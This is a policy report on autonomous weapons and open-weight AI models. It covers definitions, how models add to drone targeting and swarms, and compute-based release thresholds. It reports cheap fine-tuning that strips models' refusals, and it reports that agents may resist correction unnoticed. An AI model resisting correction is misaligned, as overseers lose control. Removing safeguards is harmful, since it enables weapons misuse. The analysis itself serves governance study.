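# Autonomous weapons thresholds for open-weight AI models and international notification before release

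## Open-weight models, autonomous weapons and the idea of a threshold

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and change it. An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Open-weight models are relevant to autonomous weapons because software that recognises objects, plans routes or steers machines is as useful to an army as to a farm or a warehouse, and a developer who publishes it cannot control who uses it. Governments have mostly dealt with the two subjects separately, in arms-control talks and in AI policy, but this has begun to change. Before the May 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, US media named autonomous weapons and the misuse of open-source tools among the AI topics for discussion.

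The policy questions are whether some open-weight models would help enough with building autonomous weapons to justify a check before publication, and whether states should review such releases or warn one another of them. Answering these questions requires a threshold that separates the models worth checking from the many that are not. No government, AI company or treaty body appears to have set one for autonomous weapons.

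### What a developer gives away with the weights

A neural network performs a long series of simple calculations, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They start at more or less random values and are changed over many examples to improve the network's outputs. A small image-recognition model has a few million weights and runs on a phone, while a large language model can have hundreds of billions and needs several data-centre processors. In both cases, the trained weights are stored in a set of files. Anyone with those files, a short program describing the network's layout and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's permission or an internet connection. Running offline matters for a machine that has to work under radio jamming.

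A closed model's files stay on the developer's servers. Users send requests and receive answers, and the developer can log both, refuse a customer, close an account or change the model quickly.

Open-weight models are also less open than open-source ones, although news reports often use the terms interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024 that requires the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Many developers of open-weight models publish the weights but withhold the training data and much of the training code, and some attach a licence that forbids certain uses. Lacking the data and code is only a slight handicap for someone fitting a model into a drone, but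 it matters more to an outside examiner, because the training data could show whether the developer had used military imagery.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, partly because copies spread. Meta released its first LLaMA language model only to approved researchers in February 2023, but within about a week someone had put the weights on a file-sharing network, and Meta's takedown requests could not recall the copies. A developer who publishes weights deliberately has even less chance of recalling them. Hosting sites can make a model harder to find by removing it, but they cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded.

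Releasing a model's weights also makes its refusals easier to remove. Developers train models to decline certain requests, but fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new data) can undo this. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 chat models with a single graphics processor and less than $200. Fine-tuning can also add skills, so the model somebody later uses may differ from the one the developer tested. Nobody can monitor that use, because there are no central logs, and there is no account to close. A licence clause against military use deters only people who are worried about being sued.

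Closed models are not safe either, because thieves can steal their weights and determined users can get around their refusals. But a developer who discovers misuse of a closed model can still respond, which is mostly impossible once the weights are published. A published model stays available even as it becomes less valuable relative to newer ones.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The effect of releasing an open-weight model depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. Researchers usually measure this gap in months, counting back from the best open model to the first closed model that scored as high. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed by about three months on average on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, put the gap at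 four to eight months in a December 2025 report. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones in September 2025. It found the widest difference in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best.

These findings date from late 2025, and later releases may have widened or narrowed the gap. They support "months rather than years" for that period, but not a much more precise figure. Each also has limits. An index built from benchmarks can overstate the abilities of models tuned to well-known tests. A count of months covers only the closed models that companies have released, not those still in their laboratories. CAISI evaluated only one developer, and it is an agency of a government that openly competes with that developer's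 country.

The larger problem is that these comparisons measure general ability, mostly in language, mathematics and code, rather than how well a model picks out a vehicle in shaky aerial video or flies without satellite navigation. For skills that appear first in large closed models, a lag of some months would give governments warning, because they could find the skill in a closed model and expect it in an open one soon after. Researchers have published small vision models openly for years, so for these there may be no lag and therefore no warning.

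### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means attacking it. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) finds that most definitions share this core, including the International Committee of the Red Cross's. It does not depend on artificial intelligence. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980, searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires without operator input during the engagement.

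The main international definition comes from a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN-backed treaty under which states discuss these weapons. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Paragraph 25 of the report gives a "working characterization" of a lethal autonomous weapon system. In substance, such a system joins at least one weapon to technological components, and together they can identify a target, choose it and attack it without an operator stepping in.

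Delegates argued over this paragraph until the end of the session. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a session document dated 31 August that contains the chair's suggestions on paragraph 25 alone. Three days later, with a day and a half left, the chair asked delegations not to discuss the paragraph yet because it might still change, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

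Shortly before adoption, the chair read out the group's understanding of the wording. According to a machine transcript published by the United Nations, which is not an official record, he explained that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows. Neither a system's design purpose nor its primary function matters; delegations had proposed wording based on these criteria, but the group did not adopt it. He also said that a system still falls under the characterisation if people give it a category of targets and it determines which objects within that category to attack. He distinguished this from a "specific group of targets", which the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified.

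The text is not binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, and in November the treaty's review conference agreed only to continue work for another two years. The text is still the closest thing to a common definition among the treaty's 128 parties, which include the United States, Russia and China.

An explosive-carrying quadcopter whose pilot selects the target and carries out the attack is a remotely piloted weapon, not an autonomous one, under both the American definition and the CCW's. For example, a pilot watching the drone's video feed through goggles might notice a truck, judge that it is a military one and fly the drone into it. The drone would still be remotely piloted if software held it steady in the wind and even drew boxes around vehicles on the pilot's screen.

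The same quadcopter can also fly with a computer instead of a pilot. An operator enters a stretch of road, a time limit and a category, such as armoured vehicles, and launches it. The drone searches the road, compares its camera images with the category and dives at whatever matches. The operator may not know precisely which vehicle it will strike, or when and where, which News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes as typical of such weapons. The drone is autonomous under the directive. It is also autonomous under the CCW text, because choosing the category in advance does not amount to choosing the target.

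A third design is close to the threshold. The pilot picks out the truck, jamming cuts the radio link, and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres. This drone fits the Defense Department's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which is one intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. If the drone also has a search mode that its crew never intends to use, lawyers could argue for either classification, because the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on intended use and the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do. On the chair's reading of the CCW text, the search mode should be enough to make the drone autonomous.

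### The model is not the weapon

All three drones could carry the same recognition model. It could draw the boxes on the pilot's screen, hold the lock on the truck during the final approach, or find the armoured vehicle unaided. One of the drones is autonomous because of how its builders have connected the model to a camera, a flight controller and a fuse, and because of the orders they have given it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) similarly describes a lethal autonomous weapon as sensors and computer algorithms that identify a target and use an onboard weapon against it. A model supplies some of the algorithms, but it has no sensor, warhead or rules of engagement, which are the orders that tell armed forces when they may use force.

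For this reason the legal definitions of the weapon do not carry over to the model. The CCW experts wrote of "technological components" and of capability, but their characterisation covers the combination of weapon and components. A model is a component with capabilities, and only the combination can engage a target. Sari draws a related line between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems, which give human commanders assessments and recommendations but do not apply force. In his account, the law on weapons governs autonomous weapons because they are weapons. A set of files on a download site is further from the use of force than even a decision-support system in a headquarters.

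Duties under the law of war have the same limit. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, but a company that posts weights online is not planning an attack. States also conduct legal reviews of new weapons, but there may be no weapon to review when the weights are published, and an armed group that later builds one is unlikely to conduct a review.

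The final version of the CCW experts' report dropped its references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), and Austria's delegate regretted the loss of an earlier paragraph on manufacturing. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activity, or require anyone to share source code or training data. A rule on the release of models would apply at the stage that the final text leaves out, so it would need its own definition, based on what a model contributes to a weapon that somebody else assembles.

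### Threshold, review and notification

A capability threshold is one way to write such a definition. It is the level of ability in a model at which a stated duty begins, and it has four parts: an ability, a way to measure it, a level on that measure, and the duty that follows. In a hypothetical example, the ability is finding military vehicles in video from a moving aircraft, with no link to the ground. To measure it, testers fine-tune the model for the task and try it on recordings that the developer has never seen. The level is the success rate of a trained human observer, and the duty is to inform a national authority sixty days before publishing the weights.

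The rule needs all of its parts to work. "Models useful for autonomous weapons" loosely names an ability, but a developer could not tell from it whether a particular model qualifies. A test score that triggers no duty is only a research result. Most of the argument is likely to be about the level, because driver-assistance systems also recognise vehicles. A low level would cover much of the car industry's software, while a high one may cover nothing that armed forces and armed groups actually use. The CCW text uses "capability" to describe an assembled weapon, whereas here it describes a model under test, possibly after others have altered it.

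The duty could take either of two forms, which people easily confuse. In a pre-release review, an authority or an independent body examines the model before the developer publishes the weights. The examiners need access to the model and time to test it, and depending on their legal powers they may advise, impose conditions, or delay or forbid the release. Notification is a formal notice to other states or to an international body. It does not have to require their consent, and it can work without giving them access to the model, much as states already notify one another of certain missile launches without giving access to the missiles.

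A government could review models before release without notifying anyone abroad, or give notice of a release it has not tested. The duties also fall on different parties, since the developer submits a model for review and the state notifies other countries. A state can only give notice of a release it knows about, so unless the developer is itself a state body, an international promise to notify depends on a domestic rule, or at least a dependable habit, of companies telling their own government before they publish.

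## What an AI model contributes to an autonomous weapon

In and around a weapon, AI models recognise objects, navigate without a satellite signal, divide work among machines, sift intelligence for possible targets, and help engineers write the software that connects the parts. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, a 2024 analysis by a US Commerce Department agency, lists similar military uses that open models might serve, including target recognition and drone swarms. It also says that the overall effect of open models on military research is unknown. The effect probably varies by job, since the models range from a few million parameters to more than 100 billion, and some jobs need far more than a model.

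### Recognising and tracking objects

A detector is a neural network that takes in an image and returns boxes, each with a label such as "truck" and a confidence score. Tracking software then links the boxes from one video frame to the next, so that the machine follows a single truck instead of treating it as a new one in each frame. For a drone with a camera, detecting and tracking objects is the task most closely tied to autonomy. Some weapons don't need this capability. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, searches for enemy radar signals and dives at their source.

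Object detectors are small models. YOLO, a widely used open family, has versions with about 3 million parameters and others with nearly 70 million. Joseph Redmon, who created the first versions, said in 2020 that he had stopped doing computer-vision research because of its military applications and privacy concerns.

A published detector is rarely ready for military use. COCO, a standard set of training photographs, covers 80 everyday categories, including cars, trucks and boats but not tanks. The builders of a weapon have to fine-tune the detector on footage of military vehicles seen from above, in poor light or partly hidden, and labelled footage of this kind is much harder to get than the model. An army at war collects such footage every day, while a small armed group may have very little. The builders also need an aircraft, a camera, a processor, a way for the software to steer, and enough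 testing to learn how often the detector mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle.

This job also has the best evidence of use in combat. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes drones of a kind already used in Ukraine, on which a vision model running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, classifies whether something is a target. The article also covers the Bumblebee, a drone that can complete an attack alone, including the final strike, once a person has selected the target. Its limits in early 2026 included short battery life and lower accuracy than a skilled human pilot. Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in June 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets with onboard AI. The agency belongs to a party to the war, and a computer found in a wreck is better evidence of what a drone could run than of how well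 it worked.

The United States is buying large amounts of similar technology. The Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from the start-up Neros after a competition, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026). Neros said that if communications fail, its winning design could fly itself to a target the operator has chosen, which makes it semi-autonomous under the American definition. Perennial Autonomy, which won an order for 8,000, advertised "autonomous engagement" but also said that operators had flown its drones in the tests. Such company descriptions do not establish whether a person or the software selected the target.

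Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported a clearer case of target selection, in which a Swedish drone chose and bombed a target itself, although it relied on a map people had drawn.

### Navigating and steering without a signal

Jamming can cut both a drone's satellite navigation and its link to a pilot. Weapons could navigate without satellites long before modern AI. The American Tomahawk cruise missile, in service since the 1980s, compares the height of the ground beneath it with a stored map. A modern drone can match its camera view to satellite pictures, or estimate its own movement from the way the ground shifts between frames. Neural networks with millions or tens of millions of parameters can help when the season or the light has changed the view, but much of the calculation is conventional geometry, and some systems need no trained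 model at all. These systems still need recent maps, motion sensors and flight tests over similar ground. Camera navigation can fail over open water or snow, or in darkness.

Steering is a separate skill, and a tiny model can be very good at it. In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Intel reported that their drone had won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots. The network that controlled it had only two small layers. It had practised in simulation for that particular course, so the result does not show that such a network could fly through an unfamiliar village.

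Robotics researchers have also begun publishing much larger models for steering, called vision-language-action models. These turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", into movements. OpenVLA, which a group led from Stanford University published in 2024, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations. It produced about six commands a second on a high-end gaming graphics card. A drone's flight controller corrects its motors hundreds of times a second, so a model like this would set the direction and leave the balancing to existing software. OpenVLA controls robot arms, and adapting it to an aircraft would take new demonstrations and many failed flights, simulated or real.

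The Pentagon's competition tests whole drones. At its August 2026 round, drones had to find and strike a target from up to 15 kilometres away, repeat part of the run after dark and cope with electronic warfare, according to ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order*. Judges also scored manufacturing and supply chains. A drone might fail because of its radio, its battery or a late shipment of parts, however good its navigation model is.

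### Assigning tasks to several machines

One operator can fly one drone by hand, but controlling twenty requires software that turns an order into tasks, gives each drone a task it can perform, and changes the plan when a drone fails. Conventional algorithms have handled task assignment for decades and usually do it faster than a language model would. A large language model, typically with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, lets the software take orders in ordinary language and deal with instructions that nobody anticipated.

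In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology, announced a $100 million prize for an "orchestrator" that turns a commander's voice, text or touch commands into actions by a mixed fleet (DIU, 2026). The contest has five phases, starting with software alone and eventually covering target acquisition and engagement, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.

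The Pentagon's drone swarm competition provides one of the better-documented military uses of an open-weight model. Two successful entries included OpenAI's open model, according to a Bloomberg article that the Los Angeles Times also published as *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that two partners had included the model in their bids and said OpenAI had not submitted its own. Two unnamed people said the model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or have authority over targeting. Bloomberg also saw a diagram in a bid document that placed OpenAI's software between the operator and the machines, in a part labelled "Orchestrator".

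It may be hard to limit an AI model to translating commands without letting it make decisions. The Pentagon's example command, to move a group of unmanned boats five kilometres east, needs little interpretation. But if the command is "Stop anything from crossing the river", software that turns it into instructions for particular drones makes some of the commander's decisions. Several defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should be limited to translation for this reason.

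No results were available by late November. The department said on 19 November that the programme was advancing, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reported that evaluators had tested entries live and that the department planned to publish results when the competition ended. There is good evidence that two bids included the open model, but not that a fielded force has used it.

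Language models also bring problems that older control software does not have. Defense One (2026) quoted researchers who warned that AI agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps, can misread an instruction or resist a correction without their supervisors noticing. The article also cited a paper in which agents built on the best-known language models refused about 98 percent of commands from military commanders. Tyler Saltsman, who co-wrote the paper, runs EdgeRunner AI, which sells an alternative to those models, so the figure needs independent confirmation. If it is even roughly right, removing refusals is a practical step in military use, and anyone with the weights can do it.

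A large model can contribute to an autonomous weapon without running on the drone itself. OpenAI told the Pentagon that it would keep its closed models in the cloud and off "edge devices", meaning the machines in the field, as a safeguard against their use in fully autonomous weapons. Transformer cites critics who reply that a model in a data centre can handle most of the steps before an attack and leave the last one to a small model on board. An open-weight model weakens this safeguard further, because an army can run it on a server near the front without depending on the developer or a distant data centre.

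### The Scout AI demonstration

The fullest public example of language models directing an armed attack is a 2026 demonstration in central California by Scout AI, an American start-up. According to TechSpot, citing a report by WIRED, it began with a command typed into the company's Fury Orchestrator software. A model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and passed parts of it to models of about 10 billion parameters, one on a self-driving ground vehicle and others on drones. These smaller models issued their own commands to the software that controlled the vehicle and drones. The vehicle drove to a set point and released the drones, which searched for the target, an unarmed truck. One drone then flew at the truck and detonated an explosive charge.

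A practical reason for this arrangement is the memory each model needs. Compressed to four bits per parameter, a common level, a 10-billion-parameter model takes up about 5 gigabytes, which a compact onboard computer can hold. A model ten times larger needs a server. Sacra, an investment-research firm whose profile repeats company claims, says the large model can run in a secure cloud or on a computer with no network connection, while the smaller ones keep working on the vehicles if the link fails.

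Accounts differ on the human role. TechSpot wrote that the strike happened without real-time human intervention. In its February announcement, Scout AI (2026) said the software submits its plan to the commander for approval before carrying it out, and that a person supervises throughout. In an April funding announcement, the company described what appears to be the same event as a "fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission". All three accounts could be true if the commander approved a plan and then only watched. Whether the system was an autonomous weapon depends on whether the order specified that particular truck or only a category of vehicle, and the company's announcements do not give the order's wording.

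The identity of the large model is also uncertain. People have described it as an open-weight model with its restrictions removed, but the company's two announcements do not confirm this. If that description is correct, the demonstration would be direct evidence for a release threshold. A brief by OODA Loop on TechCrunch's visit to the company says its work builds on existing language models, and TechSpot quotes its chief executive, Colby Adcock, on retraining such a model into "a warfighter". New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* calls the finished software proprietary, but proprietary software can be built on an open-weight model. Since the company retrains the model and can run it offline, it must have the weights. The simplest explanation is that it downloaded them, but it could also have obtained them under a private licence.

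The demonstration showed that models derived from civilian ones can relay an order through several machines, ending in a real explosion, and that a company less than two years old could build such a system. Scout AI also said it had left the vehicles' own control software unchanged, so the builders did not have to start from scratch.

Scout AI's demonstration does not prove that the system would work in a war. The company chose the place and the target, released the video, and has not said how many attempts failed. Its announcements do not mention jamming, decoys or civilian traffic near the truck. The demonstration also included no comparison with conventional software, which might have found one truck on open ground just as well. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said it is difficult to verify that such models are reliable and secure. Scout AI expected the system to need at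 least another year of development before it was ready to deploy.

The most important gap in the evidence on open release is the lack of a comparison with what developers could build without open weights. Scout AI holds four Defense Department contracts and might have obtained a suitable model under licence. An armed group could not get a licence, so open weights could make a larger difference to it, but it would also lack the instrumented vehicles, training ground and engineers.

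### Compiling target lists from intelligence

Days before an attack, some AI systems combine phone records, images, intercepted messages and informants' reports to rank people or places as possible targets. Lawyers usually class these systems as decision support rather than weapons.

The best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli system that +972 Magazine described in April 2024 from interviews with six intelligence officers. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that some officers spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The officers described a scoring model, one that compares each person's data with data on known militants. Such models can be small, and no public evidence ties Lavender to an open-weight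 model. It relied on mass surveillance data, which no model release provides.

Large language models can do different parts of this work, such as translating intercepts, summarising reports and answering analysts' questions. Chinese military research on open models has mostly focused on tasks like these. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT on a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. They had fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to answer questions and support operational decisions. Meta said its licence forbade military use and called the model outdated. The research paper on ChatBIT is evidence of interest and some competence, but it does not show that the tool was deployed.

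The evidence on DeepSeek is broader but uneven. In October 2025, Reuters described Chinese military tenders, patents and papers that mentioned the company's models, and a military vehicle that the state-owned manufacturer Norinco said ran on DeepSeek. Tenders and patents do not show that a working system exists. Because DeepSeek is a Chinese company, notifying foreign governments before it releases a model would not keep that model from the Chinese military.

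### Writing and integrating the software

Large general models can help engineers write code, find faults, prepare training data and make devices from different manufacturers work together. Open models that do these tasks well usually have tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Nearly all of this work is the same as in civilian robotics, and the finished weapon may contain no trace of the model used to develop it.

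In Scout AI's design, part of this job continues during the mission. The company says the orchestrator reads a vehicle's documentation and produces commands in the format the vehicle expects, so engineers do not have to write a separate connection for each machine. If this works reliably, it would shorten one of the slower parts of building a mixed fleet.

Open release probably adds least here. An engineer can ask a closed model about a camera driver, and the model's developer would have no reason to refuse. Open weights help mainly when the engineers work in secret, have no access to foreign services or ask about something openly military. With either kind of model, they still need people who can tell whether the code works, and machines to test it on.

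Software also cannot supply the explosives. The Pentagon ran a separate competition for small-drone payloads and said the payload made up a significant portion of a system's total cost, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Taps 5 Winners in Drone Dominance Lethality Challenge*. The Pentagon's drone makers each had to work with at least one weapons supplier. A state can arrange this easily, and armed groups have often armed commercial drones by cruder means, so the need for a payload is more likely to limit the scale and reliability of an attack than to prevent one.

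### How much of the documented use involves open models

| Use | How far it has got | Role of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Drones in Ukraine that finish an attack alone (Transformer) | In combat use | Origin of the vision model not stated |
| Neros drones with terminal guidance (Military Times) | 14,000 drones ordered from the company | Origin of the software not stated |
| OpenAI's open model in the swarm contest (Los Angeles Times) | Two bids; contest results unpublished | Confirmed by OpenAI |
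| Strike on a truck (Scout AI) | Company demonstration | Likely but unconfirmed |
| ChatBIT (Reuters) | Research paper | Llama, named by the researchers |
| DeepSeek in Chinese military projects (Reuters) | Tenders, patents, papers and one unveiled vehicle | DeepSeek models, named in the documents |

The uses closest to the battlefield rely on small vision models whose origins nobody has published. Most of the uses in which an open-weight model has been named are bids or research, and most involve language models. Disclosure explains part of this difference, because a drone maker has little reason to say which detector it started from. A threshold based only on confirmed cases would therefore focus on large language models and could miss the recognition software that contributes most to a drone's autonomy.

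### Four test cases

Four hypothetical models represent the main possibilities, and a proposed threshold should give a sensible answer for each.

The **small detector** is an object-recognition model with 10 million parameters. A university group trained it on ordinary photographs to count vehicles and pedestrians at road junctions. It runs on a cheap computer without a network connection. Its training photographs included no tanks, but fine-tuning it on a few thousand labelled images of tanks could enable it to recognise them.

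The **general model** is a large language model with more than 100 billion parameters that also accepts images and needs a server to run. It writes code, makes plans and summarises documents, and its developer has trained it to refuse requests for help with weapons. It could direct other machines or assist engineers at almost every stage of a project, although it was not made for any of these tasks.

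The **robot-control model** turns camera images and an instruction into movements. It has 7 billion parameters and was trained on data from warehouse robots and delivery drones. Users have to adapt it to each new machine. Its developer intends it for logistics companies, but following a moving van to deliver a parcel is similar to following one to attack it.

A **military derivative** is an open model that someone other than its original developer has adapted for military use. A defence company, an army laboratory or a group of volunteers removes any refusals, fine-tunes the model on labelled drone footage to find and rank military vehicles, and publishes the result. OODA Loop's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* describes a similar model, WarClaw, an assistant that EdgeRunner AI trained on real military tasks, but the brief does not mention targeting or say whether the starting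 model was open. The extra training might cost very little compared with the original training, and the original developer might never hear of it.

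## Thresholds set by computing power, named dangers or intended purpose

Governments and AI companies already have ways of deciding which technology needs extra scrutiny. The EU counts the calculations used to train a model, as the United States did for a time. AI companies list dangers and test their models for them. Export-control officials ask what an item was designed for and who will use it. A government that wanted a threshold for autonomous weapons quickly would probably adopt one of these methods, although all were made for other purposes.

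### Counting the calculations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under its AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains. The European Commission can change the threshold and can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

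The American threshold was ten times higher. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI diffusion framework, an export rule issued the same month, also used a threshold of 10^26, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). The framework exempted published weights, and the Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025.

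Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, without testing anything dangerous. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends it for these reasons as a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk. Among large language models of the same generation, those trained with more compute tend to be more capable.

### The small detector's training compute

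Developers of object detectors rarely publish their training compute, but anyone can estimate it from figures they do publish:

training compute ≈ operations per image × 3 × number of images × passes through the images

The factor of three comes from processing each image to produce its boxes, then using about twice as many operations to calculate how to adjust the network's weights.

Ultralytics, the company behind the most widely used versions of YOLO, lists a detector with 11 million parameters that needs about 29 billion operations per image. This is close to the 10-million-parameter test case. The COCO training set has about 118,000 images, and 300 passes is a common choice. This gives

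2.9 × 10^10 × 3 × 118,000 × 300 ≈ 3 × 10^18 FLOP,

which is about three million times below the EU line and thirty million times below the old American one.

The conclusion would hold even if every input were off by a factor of two or three. Ultralytics' next larger model has 26 million parameters and needs about 79 billion operations per image, which brings the total to 8 × 10^18, about a millionth of the EU figure. The largest model in the series comes to roughly 3 × 10^19. Training the small detector a hundred times to find the best settings would use about one thirty-thousandth of the EU figure.

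Retraining the detector to recognise tanks would take much less computing power than the original training. With 5,000 labelled images and 100 passes, the same formula gives about 4 × 10^16 FLOP, or one-seventieth of the first total.

A regulator could lower the threshold, as the United States did for biology, but even that threshold, 10^23, is some 30,000 times too high to include the small detector. A threshold of 10^18 would include it, along with a vast number of student projects, factory-inspection systems and phone-camera features. One graphics card can do that much training in days, so the authority would be unlikely to know who had crossed the threshold.

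### Where the larger models fall

OpenVLA, which was built on a version of Meta's Llama 2, gives an estimate of the compute for the robot-control case. Training that version of Llama 2 took about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, and the 21,500 processor-hours of robot training added at most about 2 × 10^22. The total is around 10^23 FLOP, about one hundredth of the EU threshold.

The general model could fall on either side of the threshold. Training a conventional language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (word fragment) in its training text. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists Meta's Llama-3-70B at 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which matches this formula for 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. With 100 billion parameters and the same amount of text, the general model would need 9 × 10^24, just under the threshold, and a fifth more text would put it over.

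A model's design also affects how much computing power its training takes. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so its main training run took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has fewer parameters, 405 billion, but uses all of them for each token, and its training took nearly 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Both models are open-weight, and an engineer could use either to write a drone's control software.

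Whether a compute threshold covers a military derivative depends on whether it counts the original model's training or only the new training. ChatBIT, the Chinese military version of Llama, had 13 billion parameters and about 100,000 fine-tuning records. Even if every record had 1,000 tokens, one pass through them would take only about 8 × 10^18 FLOP. A rule that counts only the new training would miss almost every derivative. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute.

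*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes adding the compute used to train the base model to the compute used for fine-tuning. Any derivative of a model above the threshold would then also be above it, including harmless ones such as a version fine-tuned to answer questions about tax returns. The proposal also counts the compute of any larger model that supplied training data, so a small model that detects tanks could cross the threshold if a large model had produced its training images. This rule might catch some dangerous derivatives, but nobody could tell from the weights alone where the images came from.

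*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set compute thresholds. The lowest threshold for licensing or monitoring is 10^22 FLOP. It would cover the robot-control model but not the small detector, which used less than 1/3,000 of that compute. The proposal with this threshold also bans post-training, including fine-tuning, above 10^23 FLOP. ChatBIT's fine-tuning would have used less than 1/10,000 of that amount.

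### Compute as a first filter

Critics of compute thresholds point out that developers keep getting more capability from each computing operation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists better data, more efficient algorithms and new model designs among the reasons, but still describes compute as useful for an initial screening, with other evaluations to follow. This is a fair reply for large language models, where the regulator mainly needs to know which few dozen developers to contact.

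The reply does not work for autonomous weapons, because an initial screening is useful only if it lets the important cases through to the next stage. Screening by compute would discard the small detector, so it would never reach a later test.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) raises another objection, that more computing each time a model is used can make up for less computing in training. In its illustrative example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might, with 10,000 times more computing at use, perform like one trained with 10^27. For weapons, the objection applies mostly to the general model, which can spend an hour planning a mission on a server. It applies less to a detector on a diving drone, which has a small battery and a fraction of a second to process each frame.

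A compute threshold also becomes harder to administer over time, as more models cross it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* cites estimates that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and two were above 10^26. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no regulator has an independent technical means of checking reported compute, so regulators mostly have to trust the figures they receive.

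### The dangers that AI companies name

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds based on potential harm rather than model size. A company names a danger, describes the ability that would make a model dangerous in that way, and promises certain safeguards once a model has that ability.

OpenAI has published two such documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes its internal approach, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its duties under Californian and European law. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines the company's plans with recommendations for the whole industry. Google DeepMind and Meta have their own frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties.

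| Document | Dangers named | Closest entry to autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement. Five further areas under research, including nuclear and radiological threats | "Long-range Autonomy", under research |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Loss of control |
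| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, at two levels; sabotage by AI systems; automated research in key fields | "Weapons development" and robotics, as examples of key fields |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misaligned models | None |
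| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Cyberattack; chemical and biological weapons | None |
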